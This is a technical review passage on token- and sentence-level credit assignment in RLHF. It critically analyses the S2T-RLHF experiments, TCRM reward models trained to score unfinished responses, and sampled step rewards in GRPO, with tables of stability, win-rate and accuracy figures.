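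S2T-RLHF's token shares add up to 1 however long the response is. The implementation turns each share into a multiplier by dividing it by the average share, $1/T$, where $T$ is the number of tokens. Apart from the effect of clipping, the multipliers therefore add up to $T$, so their total still grows with the length of the response. The total is the same when every token has the same advantage.

A more direct solution, from He et al., is to give longer responses less weight when averaging the loss. In the version with the lowest variance, the weights are inversely proportional to length, so responses of 100 and 300 tokens get weights of 0.75 and 0.25. They added the method to DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and trained a three-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles. The model needed 375 steps to reach the accuracy that DAPO alone reached in 1,000. Every token in a response still had the same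 advantage.

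## What the S2T-RLHF experiments show about stability and preference

Chen and colleagues report that training was steadier with S2T-RLHF, although in theory its unequal token weights are more likely to add noise to the updates than to remove it. Unlike most work on finer rewards, their experiments measure stability during training, and they compare several ways of assigning credit within one PPO setup.

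### Four versions of one training run

The policy was Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with nine billion parameters. Chen and colleagues trained it with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The prompts came from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. A two-billion-parameter reward model, RM-Gemma-2B, scored the responses. The main runs used a learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$, a KL coefficient of 0.15 and batches of 16.

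They compared four versions, which differ in how they weight the tokens:

- Ordinary RLHF gives every token in a response the same weight.
- The sentence-only version uses the bargaining step to set each sentence's share, then splits that share evenly among its tokens.
- The token-only version gives every sentence an equal share and lets the token network divide it.
- The combined version is the full method, with bargaining between sentences and the network within them.

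Despite its name, the token-only version also changes the balance between sentences, because equal shares give more weight to tokens in short sentences.

### Stability over the full run

The table shows averages over three seeds for an early and a late stretch of training. Chen and colleagues mark lower values as better in every column.

| Steps | Version | Objective oscillation | KL drift | Reward variance | Entropy variance |
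|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,000 | Ordinary RLHF | 0.01134 ± 0.03368 | 0.00405 ± 0.00248 | 0.107 ± 0.340 | 3.12 ± 1.79 |
| | Sentence-only | 0.00132 ± 0.02201 | 0.00372 ± 0.00126 | 0.270 ± 0.391 | 3.09 ± 1.85 |
| | Token-only | 0.00622 ± 0.02341 | 0.00455 ± 0.00177 | 0.231 ± 0.383 | 3.08 ± 1.81 |
| | Combined | 0.00101 ± 0.01299 | 0.00418 ± 0.00141 | 0.248 ± 0.366 | 2.85 ± 1.75 |
| 5,000–6,000 | Ordinary RLHF | 0.01106 ± 0.02562 | 0.00523 ± 0.00139 | 0.241 ± 0.332 | 2.95 ± 1.80 |
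| | Sentence-only | 0.00870 ± 0.02125 | 0.00619 ± 0.00190 | 0.405 ± 0.464 | 2.74 ± 1.78 |
| | Token-only | 0.00952 ± 0.01699 | 0.00902 ± 0.00264 | 0.427 ± 0.415 | 2.78 ± 1.71 |
| | Combined | 0.00719 ± 0.01361 | 0.00837 ± 0.00289 | 0.455 ± 0.424 | 2.85 ± 1.91 |

The main evidence for stability is that the PPO objective oscillated less with the combined method than with ordinary RLHF. The reduction was 91% early in training but only 35% late in training, although Chen and colleagues report an order of magnitude for both periods. Between the two periods, oscillation rose sevenfold under the combined method and hardly changed under ordinary RLHF.

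The standard deviations are larger than the differences between methods, and they can't all measure variation between three seeds. Oscillation is an average of absolute changes, so it can't be negative. Three non-negative numbers with an average of 0.00101 have a standard deviation of at most 0.00175, but the table gives 0.01299.

The standard deviations may instead describe variation between checkpoints. In that case, nearly all the changes under the combined method were close to zero and a few were very large. If the changes were normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.013, their average size would be about 0.010, ten times the reported figure.

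The averages may instead have kept the sign of each change, so that rises and falls cancelled out. They would then measure the overall trend in the objective, and the standard deviations would better measure oscillation. By that measure, the combined method is still the steadiest, with a standard deviation 61% below ordinary RLHF's early on and 47% below it later. The combined method may therefore make the objective steadier, but the tenfold reduction is doubtful.

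Clipping may also account for part of the reduction in the objective's oscillation, because it can shrink the average advantage. Reporting the average multiplier, or dividing the oscillation by the typical size of the advantages, would show how much of the reduction clipping explains.

The other columns give the method little support. Entropy variance was 9% lower than with ordinary RLHF early on and 3% lower later, which is tiny compared with its standard deviation. Reward variance was about twice as high in both periods. Chen and colleagues discount this increase because reward variance reflects the evaluator and not the updates. But they also cite lower reward variance as evidence for S2T-RLHF in their tests at higher learning rates, which is inconsistent with discounting it here.

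### More drift, more reward

The combined method had 3% more KL drift than ordinary RLHF early in training and 60% more later. Chen and colleagues point out that the extra drift came with a higher reward and no collapse. In the run they plot, the combined method finished with the most drift and the highest reward, followed by token-only, sentence-only and ordinary RLHF. In the three-seed averages, though, token-only drifted slightly further than the combined method.

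The combined method's greater drift and higher reward could simply mean that it optimised harder. Ordinary RLHF might have reached the same drift and reward with a higher learning rate. This reward is also the score used for training, and Gao and colleagues showed that such a score can keep rising after quality has begun to fall.

Comparing rewards at equal drift would be more informative. Chan and colleagues did this on film reviews and found that attention-based credit earned more reward than the ordinary policy, whose KL divergence overshot and then came back down. Cao and colleagues found a similar advantage for Shapley credit on the same task. Chen and colleagues discuss reward at a given drift for only two of their variants. In the first part of training, the sentence-only variant earned more reward than the token-only variant, with less drift. This supports sentence-level over token-level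 rewards, but it doesn't show whether the combined method earns more reward than ordinary RLHF for the same drift.

### Tests at higher learning rates

Chen and colleagues also looked at the first 500 updates at learning rates of $5\times10^{-6}$, $8\times10^{-6}$ and $1\times10^{-5}$, and presented smoothed curves as evidence.

The token-only policy did worst at all three learning rates. It moved away from the starting model fastest, and its entropy fluctuated most. The combined method drifted less than the token-only policy and improved its objective more smoothly. These tests are reasonable evidence that limiting token-level credit helps when the learning rate is high.

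The S2T-RLHF experiments are weaker evidence against using a single reward for the whole response. Chen and colleagues describe RLHF's instability as a structural consequence of sequence-level rewards, so ordinary RLHF should have become unstable as the learning rate rose. Instead, its drift stayed under control throughout, and at the highest rate, it and the sentence-only version generally stayed closest to the starting model. Low drift can mean that a policy has learned little, and the token-only policy did reach higher values of the objective. Even so, the tests don't show ordinary RLHF failing in a way that finer-grained credit prevents.

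A further test used a KL coefficient of 0.1 instead of the usual 0.15. Chen and colleagues call this a stricter constraint and report that it reduced drift for every method. But a lower coefficient penalises drift less, so the test loosened the constraint unless 0.1 refers to something else, such as a cap on the divergence.

They also tried pretraining the token network with the same data and reward model, then freezing it. This did not make training steadier, and in some settings the policy drifted slightly more than when the network started from random values and learned alongside the policy. They conclude that the benefit comes from the structure and limits of the weights, not from the network's capacity to learn. If so, it may not matter much which tokens within a sentence get the larger weights. Shuffling the weights within each sentence, a variant of the test that Hu and colleagues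 used for DATC, would test this.

### The run in which ABC and SCAR degraded

The most dramatic evidence against fine-grained credit comes from a single run at a learning rate of $1\times10^{-5}$. It included ABC, which splits the score by attention weights, and SCAR, which splits it by Shapley values. Under both methods, the KL divergence grew while the training reward swung widely, fell below zero and stayed there for much of the run. ABC's KL divergence also began to spike at about step 450. Two versions of S2T-RLHF, one with the token network trained in advance and one without, had a smoother KL divergence and a steadier reward.

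The sustained decline in reward matters because both policies were moving further from the starting model while getting worse by the measure they were trained on. The drop below zero is not meaningful in itself, since a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. Chen and colleagues attribute the decline to noise amplified by very local credit assignment.

Yet both methods had worked at a higher learning rate, $1.41\times10^{-5}$, on the same family of data. Chan and colleagues and Cao and colleagues each used that rate to train seven-billion-parameter dialogue models on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, and both reported higher rewards than with ordinary RLHF. They started from a KL coefficient of 0.2, a stronger penalty than the 0.15 that Chen and colleagues usually used. Cao and colleagues also left a fifth of the score at the end of the response. Fine-grained credit can therefore work at such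 learning rates, though perhaps over a narrower range of settings.

S2T-RLHF also differs from ABC and SCAR in how it changes the training signal. ABC and SCAR place rewards inside the response, where PPO's critic has to predict them, whereas S2T-RLHF computes the advantage first and then multiplies it by weights kept within fixed limits. Those limits could explain its steadier behaviour, regardless of granularity.

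SCAR can work with tokens, phrases or whole sentences. Running it with tokens and then with sentences at the same learning rate would have been a cleaner test, because only the unit would have changed. Cao and colleagues made a similar comparison on summaries, at a lower learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$ and with one run each. The token and phrase runs earned similar rewards per step, but 1,000 steps took 48 GPU hours with tokens and 7 with phrases.

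### Which model's answers judges preferred

Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini and the larger reward model, RM-Gemma-7B, to compare the final models. The table gives the combined method's wins and losses as percentages of all comparisons, and the rest were ties.

| Opponent | Wins, GPT-4o-mini | Losses, GPT-4o-mini | Wins, RM-Gemma-7B | Losses, RM-Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 53.0 | 36.5 | 51.1 | 39.5 |
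| Sentence-only | 54.5 | 35.4 | 49.5 | 44.6 |
| Token-only | 48.6 | 41.6 | 52.2 | 43.5 |
| ABC | 51.5 | 38.0 | 48.7 | 43.8 |
| SCAR | 48.1 | 43.1 | 45.8 | 44.1 |

The combined method leads in every row, but some leads are much stronger than others. The table gives no confidence intervals. The 16.5-point lead over ordinary RLHF with GPT-4o-mini would be two standard errors above zero with about 130 prompts, while the 1.7-point lead over SCAR with RM-Gemma-7B would need about 12,000 prompts to reach that threshold. These estimates don't account for differences between training seeds.

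The comparisons with the sentence-only and token-only versions fit poorly with the argument that sentences are the natural unit of credit. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the combined method led the sentence-only version by 19.1 points but the token-only version by just 7.0. Its lead over the sentence-only version was even larger than its lead over ordinary RLHF. These results suggest that, of the two, the token-only version produces the better final model.

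RM-Gemma-7B reverses the order, putting the combined method 4.9 points ahead of sentence-only and 8.7 ahead of token-only. The claim that sentence-level rewards give better final quality therefore depends on the evaluator more closely related to the training reward. Chen and colleagues could reply that they recommend sentence-level rewards for stability and add token weights for gains late in training, which is when their discussion says token weights mainly help. That reply treats stability and preference as separate benefits, and the sentence-only results do not show that the first leads to the second.

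In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models, GPT-4o-mini's preference for longer responses exceeded that of human annotators by 11.3 points. The preference tables for S2T-RLHF include neither response lengths nor a correction for them, so longer responses might explain part of S2T-RLHF's lead.

The order of the answers can also affect the result. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. Cao and colleagues shuffled the order when they compared summaries, which stops this bias from favouring one method. Chen and colleagues say they used the same evaluation procedure for all methods, but their description of it does not mention the order.

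### Other prompts and other models

The advantage over ordinary RLHF also held on prompts from four other datasets that the policies had not trained on. The table shows the combined method's wins minus its losses, in percentage points, as judged by RM-Gemma-7B.

| Prompts | Lead over ordinary RLHF | Lead over ABC | Lead over SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (training dataset) | 11.6 | 4.9 | 1.7 |
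| RealToxicityPrompts | 3.0 | −2.0 | 7.2 |
| AdvBench | 9.1 | 11.1 | −5.2 |
| ToxiGen | 3.2 | −4.0 | 0.2 |
| SafeRLHF | 8.2 | 0.6 | 4.2 |

The combined method beat ordinary RLHF on all five datasets, but by only about three points on the two toxicity datasets. It lost three of its ten comparisons with ABC and SCAR and led by less than a point in two others. Four of the datasets test how models handle harmful requests and toxic language, but the evaluator judges only which of two answers is better overall and does not measure how often a model complied with a harmful request or wrote something toxic.

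Two replications with smaller policies gave larger leads, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge in both. Chen and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B against RM-Gemma-7B in the first, and Qwen3-4B against a Skywork reward model built on the same Qwen model in the second.

| Policy | Opponent | Wins (%) | Losses (%) | Ties (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Ordinary RLHF | 58.1 | 28.4 | 13.5 |
| | ABC | 50.9 | 31.8 | 17.3 |
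| | SCAR | 45.6 | 35.3 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary RLHF | 56.8 | 29.8 | 13.4 |
| | ABC | 50.9 | 31.5 | 17.6 |
| | SCAR | 46.3 | 35.6 | 18.1 |

In the two replications, S2T-RLHF leads ordinary RLHF by 29.7 and 27.0 points, compared with 16.5 points with Gemma-2-9B. This is the strongest evidence for S2T-RLHF, because it comes from two model families and two training reward models. The judge's biases could still affect both replications in the same way. The replications measured only preference, so the evidence on stability comes only from Gemma-2-9B.

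### What each part of the method contributes

To test whether the particular allocation rules matter, Chen and colleagues replaced one stage at a time and kept the other unchanged. The next table shows wins and losses against ordinary RLHF.

| Shares between sentences | Shares within sentences | KL drift | Objective oscillation | Wins (%) | Losses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Token network | 0.00418 | 0.00101 | 53.3 | 38.3 |
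| Equal | Token network | 0.00455 | 0.00622 | 51.4 | 38.8 |
| Proportional to length | Token network | 0.00443 | 0.00229 | 51.1 | 41.3 |
| Bargaining | Equal | 0.00572 | 0.00132 | 48.5 | 39.1 |
| Bargaining | Linear layer and softmax | 0.00452 | 0.00192 | 52.9 | 38.5 |

The full method has the best figure in every column, and Chen and colleagues conclude that both of its allocation rules contribute. But some of the differences are very small, such as the 0.4-point drop in win rate when a linear layer and a softmax replace the token network. The full method's result against ordinary RLHF also varies between comparisons, from 53.3% to 38.3% here to 53.0% to 36.5% in the main one, so differences of a point or so between rows don't show that one rule is better.

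The second row is the token-only version, and its drift and oscillation match the early figures in the stability table. The fourth row should likewise match the early figures for the sentence-only version. Its oscillation does, at 0.00132, but its KL drift is 0.00572 in this table and 0.00372 in the stability table, so one of the two drift figures is probably a misprint.

The conclusion about drift depends on which figure for the sentence-only version is right. If it is 0.00372, the sentence-only version drifted less than the full method, and the token network increased drift. If it is 0.00572, the full method reduced drift, but the sentence-only version drifted 41% more than ordinary RLHF early in training. The lower figure fits better with the tests at higher learning rates, where the sentence-only version stayed close to the starting model.

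In the third row, shares are proportional to length, so the average token weight is the same in every sentence before clipping. This version therefore changes credit only within sentences, which makes it a truer token-only version than the one labelled token-only. Its oscillation was 0.00229, compared with 0.00622 for the version with equal shares and 0.01134 for ordinary RLHF early in training.

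If these figures are reliable, much of the early instability blamed on token-level credit came from giving every sentence an equal share regardless of its length. Training that adjusted credit within sentences, with limits on the weights, had a steadier objective than ordinary RLHF. The bargaining step may improve on this. The results do not show that token-level credit is harmful in itself.

### Running time and acknowledged limits

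A PPO step takes 81.5% longer with S2T-RLHF than with ordinary RLHF. On one A100 GPU, a step took 11.67 seconds with ordinary RLHF, 13.24 with ABC, 21.18 with S2T-RLHF and 26.98 with SCAR. Nearly all the extra time in S2T-RLHF, 8.81 seconds per step, is spent scoring copies of each response with a word deleted. Bargaining adds 0.12 seconds and the token network 0.61. Chen and colleagues suggest storing scores for reuse, deleting fewer words or training a model to predict each sentence's influence.

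The S2T-RLHF experiments used only PPO and a few models and reward models. The paper cautions that the method may not remain stable under every shift in preferences or every adversarial prompt.

The extra time also makes the comparison with ordinary RLHF less fair, because Chen and colleagues gave each method the same PPO budget but not the same running time. Ordinary RLHF could complete about 1,800 steps in the time S2T-RLHF needs for 1,000. It could also use that time to process larger batches. If running time grows in proportion to batch size, each batch could hold 80% more responses, which would cut the variance of the average gradient by about 45%. Since the batches held only 16 responses, this change might steady training as much as reweighting the tokens does.

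## Reward models trained to score unfinished responses

S2T-RLHF avoids scoring unfinished responses, but methods that assign credit from prefix scores have to score them, and ordinary reward models do this badly. Nikulkov, a researcher at Meta, proposed temporally coherent reward modelling (TCRM), which trains the reward model's score at every token to predict the score of the finished response.

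### Scores halfway through a response

Nikulkov trained ordinary reward models from seven starting models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and tested them on held-out comparisons from Skywork, a public preference dataset. The reward models picked the preferred response 84% to 94% of the time when given both complete responses, but 48% to 60% of the time, little better than guessing, when given only the first half of each.

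Ordinary reward models do badly on half a response because their training loss covers only the last token. A TCRM model reached 88.9% on the same task, so the first halves contain enough information to do much better. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) also found that cutting the responses in preference data to 40% or 50% of their tokens barely changed the accuracy of reward models trained on them.

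Their scores also jump from token to token. With Llama 3.1 8B as the starting model, the typical change between neighbouring tokens (the root mean square) was 3.0 points, nearly as large as the typical gap of 3.7 between a token's score and the final score. Li and colleagues' method, RED, uses these changes as token rewards, which may partly explain its poor results with GRPO. Low scores for early text also distorted the critic's estimates in Yuan and colleagues' experiments on long mathematics solutions.

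*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) reported a more encouraging result, with the correlation between partial and final scores rising from 0.51 after the first block of tokens to 0.97 after the third. But it calculated the correlation across 50 different prompts, and some prompts may get high scores whatever the response, which would raise the correlation. Nikulkov's test avoids this problem by comparing two responses to the same prompt.

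The accuracy of a reward model on unfinished text may also depend on where the text stops. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (2024) reports that ordinary reward models stay accurate on text that ends at a natural break. The midpoint of a response usually isn't such a break. *TreeBoN* (2024) scored responses sentence by sentence and still called the partial scores "chaotic and not accurate". Sentence rewards may therefore be more accurate than token rewards, but choosing better break points does not reliably make partial scores accurate.

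### What the usual loss leaves open

*A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) had already given the theoretical explanation. The paper studies methods that steer a frozen language model as it writes. For each candidate token, these methods add a multiple of the reward model's score for the resulting prefix to the token's log-probability. Rashid and colleagues proved that the Bradley-Terry loss on complete responses allows prefixes to have any score. A reward model that gave every unfinished response a score of zero could still rank finished responses perfectly and minimise the loss, but it would give no guidance before the last token.

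The theorem describes only what the loss permits, so it doesn't establish what a network will learn. A network uses the same parameters to score prefixes and complete responses, so some of what it learns from complete responses may help it score prefixes. The two largest ordinary models in Nikulkov's test reached 60%.

To solve this, Rashid and colleagues applied the Bradley-Terry loss to prefixes as well, pairing the first $i$ tokens of the preferred response with the first $i$ of the rejected one. This raised the average reward for summaries of Reddit posts from 1.57 to 2.36, with standard errors of about 0.2. Part of the gain came from sampling tokens, since the greedy version, which always takes the token with the highest combined score, reached 2.06.

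The solution assumes that every prefix of the preferred response is better than the corresponding prefix of the rejected one, although a response can start badly and end well. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) points out that preference data contain only one or a few continuations of each prefix. A prefix that leads only to mediocre responses may therefore score higher than one that could lead to the best response.

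### Two added losses

TCRM makes no assumption about which prefix is better. Its target for each prefix is the average final score over the ways the response might continue:

$$r_\phi(x,y_{\le t})=\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\,\big|\,x,y_{\le t}\big].$$

Nikulkov adds two penalties to the Bradley-Terry loss, called lookahead consistency and smoothness:

$$L_{\mathrm{look}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\big(r_\phi(x,y_{\le t})-\mathrm{sg}[r_\phi(x,y)]\big)^2,\qquad L_{\mathrm{smooth}}=\sum_{t=2}^{T}\big(r_\phi(x,y_{\le t-1})-\mathrm{sg}[r_\phi(x,y_{\le t})]\big)^2.$$

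The stop-gradient operator $\mathrm{sg}$ makes training treat the later score as a constant, so the loss moves only the earlier score, towards the later one. The main models use weights of 0.01 for lookahead consistency and 0.1 for smoothness.

To see why the lookahead penalty leads to an average, let $Z$ be the final score and $f$ the score of a prefix. The expected penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Z-f)^2\mid y_{\le t}\big]=\mathrm{Var}(Z\mid y_{\le t})+\big(\mathbb{E}[Z\mid y_{\le t}]-f\big)^2.$$

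Only the second term depends on $f$, and it is zero when $f$ equals the average final score. If three quarters of the continuations end with a score of 2 and the rest with −2, the best score for the prefix is 1.

The smoothness penalty leads to the same target, as working backwards from the last token shows. Just before the last token, the best score is the average final score from that point. One token earlier, it is the average of those averages, which equals the average final score from that earlier point. This argument needs the stop-gradient, because without it, minimising all the differences together would pull each score towards the midpoint between the previous score and the expected next one.

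PPO's critic learns to predict the same quantity. Monte Carlo value learning fits the critic's prediction at every prefix to the eventual reward, which is the lookahead loss when there is a single reward at the end and $\gamma=1$. Temporal-difference learning instead fits each prediction to the next one, as the smoothness loss does. TCRM uses the reward model's own final score in place of the observed reward. *Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency* (2025) had already used a loss related to temporal-difference learning to train text classifiers on prefixes, and Nikulkov adapted that loss to reward models as a baseline, TC-λ.

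The averages cover continuations like those in the training data, which may differ from what the policy would write.

### A wrong number in a list

In one example, the prompt asks for the first ten Fibonacci numbers and the response is "0,1,1,2,3,5,10,13,21,34", with 10 where 8 should be. The ordinary reward model's score fluctuates throughout. The TCRM score drops sharply at the 10, then partly recovers as correct numbers follow. In another version, the TCRM score falls when the response adds an eleventh number.

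These scores predict the final score, so a drop does not necessarily mean that a token is wrong. For a question about the capital of Italy, the score of the response "It is Rome" falls at "It is" and rises at "Rome". The score falls because this reward model gives higher scores to direct answers, even though "It is" contains no error.

### Accuracy on complete and half responses

Nikulkov also compared TCRM with ImplicitPRM, which needs no extra loss to score prefixes. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, built it by using a language model $\pi_\theta$ as the reward model and defining its score as a log-probability ratio, the same quantity that RTO uses for token rewards. Adding the ratios up to token $t$ gives a score for the prefix:

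$$q_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t}\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\big|\,x,y_{\le t}\big].$$

The right-hand side lies between the average final score and the highest one. With $\beta=0.05$, the value used in both papers, it is close to the highest. For example, a prefix whose continuations score 1 or 0 with equal probability gets 0.97, although their average score is 0.5.

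Each cell of the table shows the accuracy on complete responses followed by the accuracy on first halves, both in percent.

| Starting model | Ordinary | ImplicitPRM | TC-λ | TCRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9 / 48.0 | 78.2 / 73.6 | 84.0 / 52.6 | 84.2 / 63.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5 / 52.3 | 79.8 / 75.3 | 86.5 / 54.9 | 86.5 / 57.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3 / 50.4 | 83.3 / 78.0 | 89.7 / 64.5 | 89.7 / 78.1 |
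| Qwen3 8B | 90.3 / 52.0 | 83.0 / 77.8 | 90.0 / 62.0 | 90.4 / 74.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.2 / 60.1 | 83.4 / 79.7 | 92.5 / 86.3 | 93.6 / 88.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5 / 60.1 | 82.6 / 78.3 | – | 93.6 / 88.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6 / 51.1 | 84.4 / 79.8 | 92.3 / 71.7 | 92.5 / 84.7 |

TCRM stays within 0.6 points of the ordinary model on complete responses and improves accuracy on first halves by 5 to 34 points. ImplicitPRM beats TCRM on first halves at three of the six Qwen sizes, but it loses 6 to 11 points on complete responses. Some of that loss may come from the training set-up. Nikulkov trained ImplicitPRM with different software and a learning rate 20 times lower, because training was unstable in the software used for the other models.

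The large jump between Qwen3 8B and 14B may not be due to size alone. Nikulkov halved the effective batch size for the two largest models, which doubles the number of updates over the same data. The ordinary model and TC-λ also improve from 8B to 14B.

The penalties need careful weighting. With Llama 3.1 8B, the lookahead consistency penalty alone, at a weight of 0.01, gave 77.9% accuracy on the first halves of responses without reducing accuracy on complete responses. At a weight of 1, accuracy on complete responses fell to 72.8%.

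Accuracy also depends on the data. A TCRM model trained on Skywork scored 84.6% on the first halves of Skywork responses, 71.1% on those from the UltraFeedback dataset and 58.0% on those from HH-RLHF. Its accuracy on complete responses fell similarly, from 92.1% to 75.4% and 62.6%. On RewardBench 2, a separate test of complete responses, TCRM scored higher than the ordinary model with Qwen3 8B (53.2 against 47.4) but slightly lower with the 14B model (71.1 against 72.2).

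Nikulkov also tested whether the scores are conditional expectations and found that they are only approximately so. The error was positively correlated with the current score, so prefixes with high scores tended to finish even higher than predicted. The score also often jumped sharply at the last token, because until then the response could still have continued.

### Finding the first wrong step

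*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model can find where a response goes wrong, which is a different task from predicting which response people prefer. It contains 3,400 step-by-step mathematics solutions, and experts marked the earliest wrong step in each, if there was one. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones. A model that is right on 50% of the flawed solutions and 90% of the correct ones gets 64, and a model that calls every solution correct gets zero.

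For this test, Nikulkov trained a TCRM model on mathematics solutions labelled only by whether the final answer was right. The model flagged a step as wrong if the score fell too far between the step's start and end.

| Reward model | Training labels | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Each step | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Each step | 73.5 |
| TCRM, mathematics | Final answers | 44.9 |
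| ImplicitPRM | Final answers | 43.2 |
| Attention-based credit (ABC) | Final answers | 24.7 |
| TCRM, general preferences | Whole-response comparisons | 23.7 |

The model in the last row, built on Llama 3.1 8B, is the most relevant to human feedback. It could usually predict which response people preferred from half of each, but was poor at locating mathematical errors. It may detect a better response early from its style or general approach, without identifying the words that make it better.

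TCRM's lead over ImplicitPRM is fragile. Nikulkov used GSM8K, one of the benchmark's four parts, to choose the rule and threshold for flagging steps. On the other three parts, TCRM averages 36.9, while a version of ImplicitPRM without the reference model averages 37.8.

On hard problems, a correct final answer is also weak evidence that the steps are correct. Zheng and colleagues found errors in 51.8% of the solutions that reached the right answer on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, compared with 3.5% on GSM8K. Better labels for whole solutions can partly make up for this. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) reached an average of 64.3 with one label per solution, but its data came from PRM800K, where people had checked each step. A solution therefore counted as correct only if all its steps were. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still found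 step labels particularly important for this benchmark.

### The reward model as PPO's critic

Nikulkov then used TCRM to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with PPO. The runs used $\lambda=1$ and applied the KL penalty as a separate loss, so the return-to-go at every token was just the final score. TCRM had learned to predict that score, and a frozen copy could supply both the reward and the baseline:

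$$A_t=r_\phi(x,y)-r_\phi(x,y_{<t}).$$

The experiment used the dense scores as the critic and gave the policy no extra reward for them, so it tests whether better value estimates help PPO. Errors in this baseline add noise but no bias, so freezing it is fairly safe even as the policy moves away from the training data.

In a second version, Nikulkov trained a small LoRA adapter on top of TCRM as the critic. The table lists the resources each version needed on eight H100 GPUs.

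| | Ordinary PPO | TCRM, LoRA critic | TCRM, frozen critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak GPU memory (GB) | 75.1 | 54.9 | 54.8 |
| Time per step (seconds) | 66.4 | 67.7 | 54.1 |
| Time updating the critic (seconds) | 12.4 | 13.0 | 0 |

Both versions used 27% less memory, but only the one with the frozen critic shortened each step, by 19%. Nearly all of that reduction in time came from no longer updating the critic.

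Final quality did not improve. Gemini 3 Pro compared the LoRA version of TCRM with ordinary PPO on 1,000 prompts, seeing each pair in both orders. It preferred TCRM on 33.7% of prompts and ordinary PPO on 34.3% ($p=0.85$). The rest were ties or cases where the preference depended on the order. The gap has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so a true difference of around five points in either direction is still possible. Gemini did not judge the frozen version, but a held-out reward model scored it similarly to ordinary PPO.

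The frozen version also had 26% less KL divergence. The TCRM runs earned higher held-out scores than ordinary PPO at the same divergence, so the reduction is not only due to the policy learning less. Nikulkov suggests that the frozen critic avoids noise from imperfect critic updates, but does not report how much the results varied between seeds.

Part of the benefit may come from TCRM being accurate from the first step, whereas an ordinary critic took 20 to 30 steps to become accurate. Freezing the policy for 25 steps while an ordinary critic trained gave a worse result, but those steps also used prompts that could have trained the policy. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), training the critic beforehand made optimisation more stable.

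*Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported better final quality than PPO for an earlier method with a frozen value model. The method trains the value model on preference data and uses its prediction for each token directly as the advantage. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, it scored 42.6% on AlpacaEval, compared with 35.0% for PPO. But PPO had barely improved on the starting model's 34.4%, so it may have been a weak baseline. With a Llama 3 8B that had only been fine-tuned on example answers, the lead over PPO was 0.2 points. The advantage calculation also leaves out the score of the finished response, so errors in the predicted values can bias the update.

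Using one model as both reward and critic does not protect against flaws in the reward. *Unlocking the Critic* tried this in mathematics with a frozen critic trained on checked answers. Among attempts at the same problem with the same outcome, the critic gave longer ones lower scores. A policy trained on the raw score stopped reasoning. Correcting the score for length and then rounding it to 0 or 1 prevented this. TCRM's penalties make earlier scores agree with the final score, so they would spread such a bias to every prefix.

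## Step-level rewards when answers can be checked

TCRM learns to predict how a response will turn out. When a program can check the final answer, an experimenter can measure this directly by having the policy finish the same partial solution several times and counting the successes. This Monte Carlo estimate (one made by random sampling) gives step rewards based on real outcomes, without a reward model or human labels, so it tests finer rewards under favourable conditions. But the extra sampling takes a lot of compute. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the benefit survives when that compute is counted.

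### Credit from sampled continuations

Singh and colleagues cut each response at five fixed token positions, which gives six segments. From each cut, the policy writes $k$ new continuations, and a checker marks their final answers. The share of correct answers, $\hat p_s$, estimates the chance of success at the end of segment $s$. Each token in that segment gets the advantage

$$A_t=A+\hat p_s-\hat p_{s-1},$$

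where $A$ is the response's usual GRPO advantage.

Suppose $k=4$ continuations are sampled from each cut, and three from the second cut are correct but only one from the third. The segment between these cuts gets a credit of 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5. If half the responses in the group are correct, a correct response has $A=1$, so the tokens in this segment get 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If seven of the eight responses are correct, a correct response has $A=0.38$, and the tokens get 0.38 − 0.5 = −0.12. The update can therefore penalise a bad step in a response that reaches the correct answer, which non-negative weights on a single advantage cannot do.

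This credit also avoids the bias of methods that compute credit from the finished response. The continuations are new samples, so a segment's credit does not depend on what the policy happened to write next. On average, this credit equals the change in the chance of success, which is the segment's true advantage.

Four continuations at each of five cuts make 20 per response. They start halfway through on average, so together they are about as long as ten full responses. Along with the original response, that makes eleven, so continuations should take up about ten elevenths, or 91%, of all generated tokens. Singh and colleagues measured the same share.

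### Equal updates, equal tokens and equal time

Experimenters usually compare methods after the same number of updates. Singh and colleagues also compared them at equal compute, which they measured in two ways. One measure counts every generated token, including continuations and discarded responses, and the other counts GPU time spent on training. The project includes 1,668 runs on six Qwen and Llama models with up to four billion parameters. Many of these runs tested ways of choosing training prompts and did not test dense rewards.

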